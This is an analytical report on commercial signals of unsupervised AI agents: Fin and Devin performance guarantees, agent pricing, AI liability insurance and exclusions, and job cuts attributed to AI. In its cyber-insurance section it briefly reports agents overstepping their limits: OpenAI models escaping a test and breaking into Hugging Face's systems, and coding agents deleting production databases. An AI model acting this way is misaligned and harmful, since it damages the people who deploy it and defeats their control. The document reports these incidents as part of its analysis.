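Intercom's revenue from this retailer rises 8% while the number of conversations handled without an employee falls by a sixth. An investor would therefore be wrong to take the revenue growth as a sign of growing autonomy.

Intercom kept its resolution rate separate, and the rate still covers only conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement, so it correctly falls in this example. But even a planned handoff can include unsupervised actions, because Fin may change records in other systems before an employee sees the case. To judge how much the employee supervised, a customer would need to know which actions Fin took before the handoff.

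### Fin's two guarantees

Intercom advertises a "Million Dollar Guarantee" that, according to its *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, consists of a refund for new customers and a $1 million payment for selected large ones.

Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) offers a refund of up to $1 million to customers who aren't satisfied in their first 90 days and have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. The refund covers only what they spent on Fin, so a small shop that asked for its money back after 250 resolutions would get about $250. A customer would need more than a million resolutions in 90 days to reach the cap. Intercom can also reject requests made in bad faith and withdraw the offer at any time.

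Intercom makes a larger promise in its Fin Guarantee Success Program. It says it will pay $1 million if Fin's resolution rate doesn't reach 65%. The company says its studies found the same rate for human agents. Customers must apply, have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, and use Intercom's or Zendesk's customer-service software.

A customer with exactly 250,000 conversations and a 65% resolution rate would pay

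250,000 × 0.65 × $0.99 ≈ $161,000 a month.

The guarantee payment is therefore worth about six months of revenue from such a customer. A vendor whose agent usually resolved only half its conversations couldn't afford to offer it widely. But the payment is fixed, so it becomes less of a deterrent as customers get larger. For a customer with a million conversations a month, it equals about a month and a half of revenue.

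The threshold is also fairly low for Fin. Fin's sales page for the guarantee gives its average resolution rate as 76%, so a typical customer would clear 65% easily. Some wouldn't, since an executive at the software company Lightspeed reports on the same page that Fin resolves "up to 65%" of conversations. Because customers have to apply, Intercom may be able to turn away those whose conversations look too hard. And if the guarantee uses Intercom's ordinary resolution rate, shoppers who silently give up are counted as resolved, which helps Intercom avoid paying.

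The guarantee also gives Intercom a reason to discourage planned handoffs, since each one makes the 65% target harder to reach. A retailer that wanted people to confirm every refund could miss the target even if Fin worked as intended. The guarantee is therefore good evidence that Intercom expects Fin to finish most conversations alone, but not that this is always the right result.

### Cognition's guarantee for Devin

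Coding work is harder to price by result, because a two-line fix may take a day of investigation. In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, promised large business customers that Devin would deliver at least as much engineering value as they paid for. If it doesn't, Cognition will give them credits of up to $10 million, its chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote in *AI should earn its keep* (2026).

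Customers first pay for their Devin usage. Another Cognition agent then reviews every completed session, decides whether it produced anything useful, and estimates how long an engineer would have taken to do the same work. Near the end of the annual contract, Cognition converts the estimated hours into dollars at a "standard global rate" and compares the total with what the customer spent.

How much Cognition owes depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a customer spends $2 million and the estimator counts 16,000 useful hours. At $100 an hour, Devin has delivered $1.6 million of value and Cognition owes $400,000 in credits. At $125 an hour, Cognition owes nothing. Cognition has never published the rate, according to *Devin Bills By The Hour* in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

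Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) discloses more about the estimator. The company asked 126 users how long the work in 258 Devin sessions would have taken them by hand. It used 25 sessions to develop the estimator and tested it on the other 233. About half the estimates were within a factor of two of the user's own figure, and errors by a factor of two or three were common.

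Errors like these matter less over thousands of sessions if the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The engineers' total was 1.4 times the estimator's, so Cognition seems to have erred in its customers' favor. But the engineers knew that Cognition was asking, and they may have chosen sessions that went well. Engineers also differed consistently from one another, so the estimator could overstate Devin's value to a company whose engineers are unusually fast.

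A bigger problem for judging supervision is that the estimator counts what Devin produced and doesn't appear to subtract the time people spent checking it. If Devin does ten hours' worth of work and an engineer spends six hours reviewing it, Devin still seems to get credit for all ten. When a session produces code, the estimator counts the work if at least one pull request was merged, whether a careful engineer or another AI approved it. Devin could therefore meet the guarantee at a company whose engineers reviewed every line.

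| | Fin refund | Fin Success Program | Devin guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Customer is dissatisfied within 90 days | Resolution rate below 65% | Estimated value below spending |
| Who judges | The customer | Apparently Intercom, by its own metric | Cognition's agent |
| What the customer gets | Fin fees back, up to $1 million | $1 million | Free usage, up to $10 million |

The refund is the smallest promise for most customers, but the hardest for the vendor to avoid by changing a definition. Cognition's promise is the largest, but it pays in credits, which cost Cognition less than cash and are worth little to a customer who wants to stop using Devin.

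Neither company appears to have announced a payout. A Cognition customer that signed an annual contract in June 2026 won't reach the comparison until about the middle of 2027. Intercom has had longer, but the lack of an announcement could mean that Fin always reached 65%, that few customers enrolled, or that Intercom paid privately. If the companies published how many customers enrolled and how many were paid, readers could tell these explanations apart, and either guarantee would be much better evidence.

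### How other vendors charge

Payment by result is spreading, but most companies still don't use it. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI has started letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

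Salesforce has repeatedly changed how it charges for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. It first charged $2 per conversation, then added a price of $0.10 per action in May 2025 (Salesforce, 2025). Late that year its chief executive, Marc Benioff, signaled a return to seat pricing because customers wanted flexibility and predictable bills, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm*. In July 2026 the company introduced a ready-made customer-service agent at $2 per resolution. By October it was selling Agentforce by credits, conversations, users and resolutions at once, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

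The July price was still $2, but customers no longer pay for conversations the agent fails to resolve. Salesforce says Agentforce has resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on Salesforce's own help site. At that rate, $2 per resolution is $1.40 per conversation, so Salesforce earns 30% less than it would have under the old terms. This suggests some confidence in the agent. The earlier move toward per-seat pricing is much weaker evidence of doubt, since customers can dislike unpredictable bills even when an agent works perfectly. Salesforce has also agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion, so Fin's terms may change again.

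Zendesk has moved furthest from charging for unsupervised work. Its older plans charge $1.50 or $2 for each resolution by AI and nothing if a person has to take over. Zendesk Unlimited, introduced in November 2026 and available in early access, has no seat fees and charges from $0.99 for each issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both". The humans are the customer's own employees, so this charge replaces their seat fees and does not pay for their labor. But Zendesk could earn the same revenue from a customer whose staff answered every question by hand as from one whose AI agents answered them all.

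Zendesk's chief executive told Tutova that agents resolve 80% to 90% of support interactions at the company's most advanced customers. Readers can't confirm that figure from the new plan's revenue. Zendesk also evaluates whether each outcome counts itself, although it lets customers see the results.

### Refunds and liability for harm

A vendor that refunds its fee covers only a small part of what a bad agent can cost. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly tells 500 shoppers that they can return a $200 coat after the deadline, and the shop honors the promise and refunds $100,000. If the shoppers ask for no more help, each conversation would count as a resolution under Fin's rules, and the shop would also owe $495 in fees.

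None of these guarantees would cover the $100,000. Intercom would refund at most the Fin fees. Its $1 million payment could exceed what a customer has spent in the first few months, but Intercom pays it when the resolution rate is low, and these 500 mistakes would raise the rate. Cognition doesn't deduct for defects that engineers find after merging, so a bug that broke the shop's checkout could still count as productive work.

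Smaller vendors' guarantees are similar. Fini (2025) lets large customers cancel and owe nothing for the first 90 days if its agent misses performance benchmarks. Richpanel ties a refund to the resolution rate and excludes conversations that the customer's policy requires a person to handle, such as fraud reviews. None of these vendors publicly offers to pay for harm its agent does, though a large customer may be able to negotiate broader liability in a private contract.

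Fin's fee leaves little room to cover customers' losses from its mistakes. If one resolution in 10,000 caused a $5,000 loss, the expected loss would be 50 cents per resolution, about half of Fin's price. A vendor that accepted such losses without raising its price would have to believe that serious mistakes were much rarer than that. Accepting them would be a far stronger sign than a refund that agents were moving to unsupervised operation, provided the contract didn't require a person to approve each action first. For now, customers have to bear those losses themselves or find an insurer willing to cover them.

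## Insurance for what agents do

An insurer might cover the $100,000 that the shop lost when its agent wrongly extended the return deadline on 500 coats. Because insurers pay for such mistakes with their own money, the terms they offer could show how far they trust agents to work alone. A few insurers now sell this cover in limited amounts, but many others are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

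### How an insurer sets the price

An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms, has to estimate how often losses will happen, how large they will be, and how likely they are to hit many customers at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a pricing formula for agents that can be simplified to

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin).

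Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent, and the adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 120,000 conversations a year and one in 10,000 leads to a $5,000 loss. The insurer should expect 12 losses costing $60,000 in total. If it adds 30% for correlated losses and wants a 20% margin, the premium is $78,000 / 0.8 = $97,500, or about 81 cents per conversation. But if the true rate is three in 10,000, expected losses are $180,000 and the insurer loses money.

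Agents have little claims history to show which rate is right, and Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs. The size of a loss is just as hard to estimate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, lists losses from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS wrongly attributes all of these losses to AI systems confidently generating false content. The settlement concerned pirated books, and another listed loss came from a fraud in which criminals used deepfakes. An underwriter would price these risks separately, which would narrow the range for each, though probably not enough to make the estimates reliable.

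Past claims also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a customer that kept upgrading would end a one-year policy with an agent able to handle tasks eight times as long as at the start. Their own index suggests that AI incidents per unit of use fell about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the worst incidents became more serious. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

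Correlated losses are the hardest problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It will pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. It has to hold far more capital in the second case, and each new customer that uses the model adds another $1 million to the loss when it fails.

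Real agents fall between these extremes. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. Many developers keep a second supplier as a backup, which helps during an outage but much less if the first model has been giving subtly wrong answers for weeks. Insurers currently respond by setting low limits and excluding failures that originate with the model's supplier.

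Insurers often can't see which agents their customers run. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask them whether an agent recommends actions or executes them, how much human oversight it gets, and how often people override it. They also suggest testing the agent with ordinary tasks to estimate how often it fails, and with deliberate attacks to estimate how badly. An insurer that did all this would know much more about supervision than outsiders do, so its prices would be worth watching.

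### Four kinds of cover

Insurance that names a risk and promises to pay for it is called affirmative cover. CSIS describes several early sellers, whose products differ mainly in what triggers a payment:

| Seller | When the cover pays | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system misses an accuracy or error target agreed in advance | On the market since 2018; covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself |
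| Armilla | The AI underperforms, produces false information or breaks regulations | Backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital at Lloyd's of London; up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Someone makes a legal claim over the customer's use of generative AI | Launched in January 2026 for medium and large companies |
| AIUC | An agent causes a loss, for example by giving false information or leaking data | Up to $50 million per customer |

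Most of these triggers can occur even under full supervision. A mortgage tool can miss its accuracy target even if a loan officer makes every decision, and someone can sue over a chatbot's answer that an employee approved. AIUC's cover comes closest to insuring unsupervised action. It also includes "faulty tool actions", according to whyyoushouldjoin's *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a newsletter profile of the firm. This could include an agent refunding the wrong customer, but it is unclear from the phrase whether an employee must approve the refund first.

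Some AI insurance does not help most companies that use agents. The insurer AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but the addition excludes users of outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS points out that an underwriter can inspect a customer's own model much more easily than one the customer rents.

### AIUC-1

AIUC bases its insurance on AIUC-1, a standard for agents that it introduced in 2025. To earn a certificate, a company must pass an audit of its safeguards and meet benchmarks in technical tests, which are repeated quarterly. By contrast, ISO 42001, a broader international standard for managing AI, requires reliability testing but sets no minimum scores.

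The AIUC-1 standard doesn't require human approval in every case. In its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The company would restrict which tools the agent can use, limit the rate or size of its transactions and record each tool use. Human approval of sensitive actions is a "supplemental control" that the company may select. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also lists human review of harmful outputs among the standard's safety measures, but this review applies to outputs that have already been flagged.

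AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices the insurance. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a licensed insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, and media reports have named Beazley as a partner. AIUC therefore earns commission when it sells a policy, while another company bears most of the cost if the standard proves too lax. AIUC would still suffer if its partners lost money and left. Ship classification societies have a similar conflict of interest, but they have much longer track records to protect.

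### The ElevenLabs policy

On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers voice agents, which other businesses use for customer support, sales and scheduling. The company said the agents and their actions could now be insured "just like any other employee". But employers insure closely supervised employees too, so the comparison doesn't indicate how closely the agents are supervised.

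ElevenLabs put its agents through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The tests used scenarios modeled on real failures, including false answers and prompt injection. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust, but it doesn't say how many tests they failed.

Even a perfect score would leave the insurer uncertain about how often the agent fails. If the tests had been ordinary conversations, an agent that fails once in 10,000 would have had a 56% chance of passing all 5,835. An agent that fails three times in 10,000, and would cost the insurer three times as much, would still have had a 17% chance. Tests designed to provoke failures reveal more than the same number of ordinary conversations, but the insurer then has to guess how often real callers will create such situations.

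The announcement gives one example of an insured risk, an agent that provides incorrect information to a customer. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's co-founder, describes a policy that covers financial loss from hallucinations (false statements generated by AI) and data leakage. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't give the limit, the exclusions or any human controls the insurer requires. AIUC's maximum is $50 million per customer, but the ElevenLabs limit could be much lower.

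It is also unclear which agents are covered. ElevenLabs has more than three million voice agents in use, and the policy can cover agents its customers deploy, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. But ElevenLabs invites those customers to get their own certificates, and says that agents built on its platform are "up to 75%" of the way to certification. One customer, whose agent answers property inquiries, took four weeks to finish the process.

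The policy is still some evidence of unsupervised operation, because a person can't practically approve each sentence of a live phone call before the agent says it. ElevenLabs describes mostly automated safeguards during and after calls, including moderation software that can end an unsafe conversation and software that evaluates every call. An insurer has apparently agreed to cover some of what these agents say without prior approval. That is a real step toward unsupervised operation, but telling a caller the wrong opening hours is much less dangerous than moving the caller's money.

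### Insurers that are excluding AI

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. A company's existing policy might therefore cover an unsupervised agent without the insurer knowing that the agent exists, so the lack of a special AI policy is not evidence that a company supervises its agents.

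Insurers are now trying to remove this silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary, writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to use ISO forms to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the exclusions can apply to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. The definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create content or responses, so it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from an agent. In July, Verisk confirmed that ISO was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI.

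Individual insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley proposed wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just because someone alleged that AI was involved. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and says state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. But an insurer can file an exclusion and not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to implement its own. The filings show that insurers want the option to exclude AI claims, but the number of policies that contain an exclusion would better measure how much they use it.

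An exclusion is also weak evidence that agents need supervision. An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses or because it can't estimate them. It may also plan to sell the cover separately, as insurers did after they removed cyber risks from general policies. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand" from customers who lose cover.

### When the agent is the intruder

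Cyber insurance raises a different problem, because it usually covers a specific security event such as a break-in. The OpenAI models that got out of a test in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reported that the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. They have to decide whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker, and who is liable for what it does.

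The Hugging Face case involved a break-in by an outsider. In Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026), Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of a password. This was the case when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives a similar example from April 2026, when a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software. If the shop's agent deleted a database using access the shop had given it, a cyber insurer might argue that no security event had occurred.

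Some insurance policies cover misuse of a system by a "user", and CSIS reports that security chiefs have been advised to check whether that term means only an employee or contractor. If it does, the policy may not cover an agent's actions at all. Insurers' August policy reviews could lead to clearer cover or new exclusions, so the reviews alone don't favor either conclusion.

Insurers seem to be moving AI risks out of policies that were never priced to cover them and into smaller policies that are. The same companies are involved in both changes. Beazley is reviewing its cyber policies while reportedly backing AIUC's policies, and Trout and colleagues' report has four co-authors who work for QBE.

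That shift was still incomplete in early December 2026. Affirmative cover was available but usually stopped at $25 million to $50 million per customer, while a large company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance. OpenAI had reportedly secured only up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Insurers also had little claims data. *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers* (Hughes, 2026) described rogue agents in insurance broking as "largely theoretical".

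### Can cover reach the billions?

Trout and colleagues argue that a single company could have billions of dollars of affirmative cover by 2030, but only if insurers coordinate. The company would probably combine policies from several insurers, with each policy paying after the one below it reached its limit. The 37 co-authors include one from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which lists the report among its research. But the lead author works for AIUC, and co-authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim.

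They argue that insurers need things no single insurer has much reason to pay for, including a shared database of incidents, models of what would happen if a major AI supplier failed, common policy wording, and standards that keep up with the technology. An insurer that collects good data has a competitive reason to keep it private, so each insurer learns slowly from its own few claims.

Anesthesia is their most encouraging precedent. From the 1980s, US malpractice insurers shared their claims files with anesthesiologists, who used them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted these practices, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and drugs may also have contributed. Anesthesia changed slowly enough for lessons from old claims to remain useful, but agents may change too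 quickly for that.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. Trout and colleagues reply that the best quarter of cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, which they attribute partly to better controls. But they grouped the insurers by those same results, so luck would produce some of the gap even if every insurer were equally careful.

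The 2030 target therefore seems possible but optimistic. AIUC also has a commercial interest in the forecast. Its co-founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance for agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030, about 18 times Munich Re's forecast for the whole cyber insurance market that year.

CSIS thinks coordination among insurers won't be enough for the largest correlated losses, and wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop. Private insurers would pay up to an industry-wide limit, and the government would pay some or all of the rest. If the limit were $20 billion and a failure in a widely used model caused $60 billion of insured losses, the government could owe up to $40 billion. The United States created similar arrangements for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, after insurers refused to carry those risks alone.

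The case for a backstop is strongest for a single failure that hits thousands of companies, because one insurer can't spread that risk, however carefully it underwrites. An AI backstop is harder to design than the nuclear scheme, which covers about a hundred reactors in known places, because officials would have to decide whether thousands of scattered losses had the same cause. CSIS also proposes that the government collect incident data and license independent organizations to verify companies' safeguards. Without such checks, a backstop could encourage insurers to cover careless customers, since taxpayers would bear part of the worst losses.

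A backstop would also make insurance a poorer signpost. If coverage limits rose from $50 million to $1 billion because the government had agreed to cover the worst losses, the increase would show little about whether agents had become safer to leave unsupervised.

### Which terms would be good evidence

Buying insurance for an agent is weak evidence by itself that the agent is reliable, because a company with an unreliable agent has more reason to buy it. The terms of the policy are more informative, since the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

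A certificate shows only that a particular version of an agent passed certain tests. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model, new tools or a change in approval thresholds should trigger a fresh assessment. Human approval is optional under AIUC-1, so a company can earn a certificate whether or not its agents are supervised.

A small limit shows little because a large insurer can afford to lose the money. It may sell a few policies to learn about the market, and Trout and colleagues think providing information may be the main function of today's cover. How much a limit shows depends on how much the agent could lose before someone noticed. If a retailer's agent can issue $2 million in refunds a day and staff check the accounts weekly, it could lose $14 million between checks. A $250,000 limit would cover less than 2% of that, while a $25 million limit would cover it all.

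A policy that requires human approval is evidence that the insurer still wants supervision. The insurer could refuse a claim for an action nobody approved, so the customer couldn't rely on the policy to cover the agent's unsupervised work. A policy that expressly covers actions no person approved, such as refunds or changes to live data, with a limit close to the worst plausible loss, would be much better evidence of a move to unsupervised operation. The ElevenLabs policy may do something like this for speech, but its published terms are too vague to tell.

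Falling premiums would be useful evidence if the cover and the amount of use stayed the same. Suppose the shop's premium falls from $97,500 to $32,500. The insurer may have found that the agent makes a third as many costly mistakes, or it may now require an employee to approve the agent's answers and expect that employee to catch two-thirds of the mistakes. Competition between insurers can also lower prices, so a reader would need to check the policy's conditions and the insurer's claims costs as well as the price.

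The best evidence would be an insurer paying a large claim for an action no human had approved, then renewing the policy without starting to require human approval. This would be like a company leaving an agent's write access unchanged after a serious failure, except that the insurer would be risking its own money on another company's agent. No insurer appears to have announced such a case. If the ElevenLabs policy runs for a year, as most business insurance does, its first renewal is due around February 2027.

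## Job cuts attributed to AI: New York's form and the Challenger count

A company that dismisses people because an agent now does their work risks having to rehire them if the agent fails. But outsiders usually know only the reason the company gives, and two records of those reasons disagree. In the Challenger count, US employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts from January to November 2026, 21% of the total. New York has asked employers about automation on its mass-layoff notices since March 2025, and none is known to have cited it there.

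### How the two records are made

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reasons employers give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total through November at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. Cuts attributed to AI rose from 54,694 to 142,393 over the same period, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

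Most of the job cuts attributed to AI came early in the year. Employers had announced 112,713 by the end of July, about 24% of all job cuts to that point, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). From August to November, the share was about 14%.

An announced cut may also be years away. In November, Procter & Gamble said it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld mentions this plan alongside the month's 16,807 cuts in consumer products, so the total probably includes people who still have their jobs. Totals also depend on the counting rules. Duarte's (2025) *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, last updated in October 2026, showed more than 170,000 AI-related layoffs for the year by then, more than Challenger had counted by the end of November.

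New York's record comes from notices that employers file under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which generally requires companies with at least 50 employees to give 90 days' notice of a large layoff. On the form, the employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and then names the technology.

The act covers mass layoffs of 250 people at a site, or of 25 if they make up at least a third of its workforce. A company could therefore dismiss 200 of the 1,000 people in a New York office and tell the press that AI had replaced them. Challenger would count the cuts, but the company wouldn't have to file a notice. When the Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses, their union blamed AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). That layoff was also too small to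 require a notice.

### Has anyone ticked the box?

No employer had selected the technology option on New York's form by the end of January 2026, according to *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. In the option's first 11 months or so, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 employees, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

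The latest dated count, from May 18, is in National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), which still found no AI layoffs among "more than 160" companies. That number is so close to the earlier one that both may come from the same data. Giella wrote in December that no notice had cited AI "in the year since" the change, but this seems to repeat the spring finding. It is therefore well supported that no employer ticked the AI box in the first 11 months, and likely that none did in the first 14, but one may have done so since.

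None of the 162 New York employers ticked the box, which suggests but doesn't prove that some are not disclosing AI layoffs. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers blamed AI for 4.7% of the job cuts that Challenger counted. If each New York employer had a 4.7% chance of ticking the box, the chance of none doing so would be only about 1 in 2,300. However, the 4.7% is a share of jobs, not of employers, and a few large companies could account for most of it. If only 1% of employers had an AI layoff to report, the chance of none ticking the box would be about 20%.

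Employers may also be unsure what to report. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the checkbox mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. But National Law Review notes that the legislature never amended the act, so employers may think the answer is optional, or that AI counts only if it was the sole cause. A spokesperson for the governor says the labor department follows up with every employer to check accuracy, but some published reasons are still vague. In November the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges filed two closure notices covering 888 workers in Manhattan, and the reason listed for both is "Other", according to Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026).

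### One reason for investors, another for the state

Executives have something to gain by telling investors that AI caused a layoff. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Oxford Economics suspects some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to avoid admitting that they hired too many people. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, makes a similar point about chief executives who would otherwise have to explain their own mistakes. Blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes is called "AI washing".

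The same explanation can anger workers and politicians. In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), the head of the HR software company warned of "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. In August 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was preparing proposals to combat AI job displacement, according to LaMantia's *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (2026). The first employer to tick the box could therefore expect unwelcome attention.

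In 2024, UPS's chief executive said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make the largest layoffs in the company's history possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune (2024).

Amazon's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a public memo that the company expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. In New York, Amazon gave "economic" as its reason for layoffs and told the labor department that it no longer needed people it had hired during the pandemic. Both statements could be true, because Jassy was writing about future cuts.

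Some people read New York's count of zero as proof of AI washing. A post by random walker makes this argument about software engineers, contrasting the talk of AI replacing them with what firms report to the state. The inference is reasonable, but the count would also be zero if AI had replaced workers and every employer hid it.

A hypothetical example shows why a ticked box on New York's form should count for more than a public announcement. Suppose AI replaced the workers in 10% of large layoffs. If 60% of those employers and 20% of the others publicly credit AI, such an announcement raises the probability that AI replaced the workers from 10% to 25%. If 5% of those employers and 0.1% of the others tick New York's box, a tick raises that probability from 10% to 85%, while an empty box lowers it only to 9.6%. The first tick would therefore be much more informative than the hundreds of boxes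 left empty so far.

Oracle has come closest to a formal admission, telling investors in its annual report that deploying AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to Tech.co. Securities law makes a false statement in an annual report riskier than one in an interview, but investors are also the audience most likely to welcome a claim that AI has cut jobs.

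Broader labor data are also inconclusive. The Yale Budget Lab found in early 2026 that the mix of US occupations wasn't changing unusually fast, and an economist at the analytics firm Lightcast told Human Resources Director in October that its data showed no mass replacement. These findings count against claims of upheaval, but employers lay off or discharge more than a million people in an ordinary month, so economists could easily miss 142,393 cuts in national figures even if AI caused every one.

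### California's new law and New York's undecided one

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951, which amends the state's layoff law, on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, an employer must disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. The amendment leaves the law's size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

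The law will apply to many layoffs. California processed 622 notices covering 32,963 workers from July through November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs November 2026* (2026). Employers will no longer be able to argue that the question has no statutory basis, but they will still have to decide what "caused" means. If a company's sales fall by a tenth and its agent takes over a tenth of the work, the company can plausibly attribute layoffs to either. Connecticut began requiring a similar disclosure in October.

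New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI had displaced, whose hours it had cut, which jobs they had left unfilled because of it, and how many jobs it had created. They would also have to describe how people oversee their AI systems, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

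Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* explains that the bill covers effects "due in full or in part" to AI. A company therefore couldn't leave out a layoff just because it had a second cause. The reports would still be employers' own estimates. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes a fine of $500 a day and reports that a senator asked how anyone would know AI was the cause.

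The AI Labor Information Act was still unsigned on September 4, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). In late November, Hochul signed 40 bills and vetoed 21, including one that would have required generative AI systems to warn users about accuracy (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). It is unclear whether the act was among those 61 bills. If it wasn't, Hochul could decide as late as the end of December, based on the timetable that the law firm Seyfarth (2026) gave in June.

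### Fewer staff without a layoff

Dismissal is only one way for a company to reduce its staff. Suppose a company has 400 support workers in one New York office, an agent takes over much of their work, and the company wants 300 fewer people doing it:

| What the company does | Challenger count | New York notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 300 employees | Yes, if it announces the cuts | Yes |
| Moves 300 employees to other work | No | No |
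| Keeps its employees but ends a contract for 300 outside workers | Only if someone announces cuts | The contractor may have to file, and could give the lost contract as its reason |
| Doesn't replace people who leave | Usually not | No |

The agent does the same work in all four rows, but only the first would reliably appear in both records. The other rows may well be more common. In a survey reported by Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, very few businesses in the region had laid anyone off because of AI. They were more likely to retrain people, and some had scaled back hiring.

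A company can also lay off 300 people, hire cheaper contractors abroad and attribute the cuts to its AI agent. Challenger would then count 300 AI job cuts even though people were still doing the work, as they were at Nate.

### Salesforce's support staff

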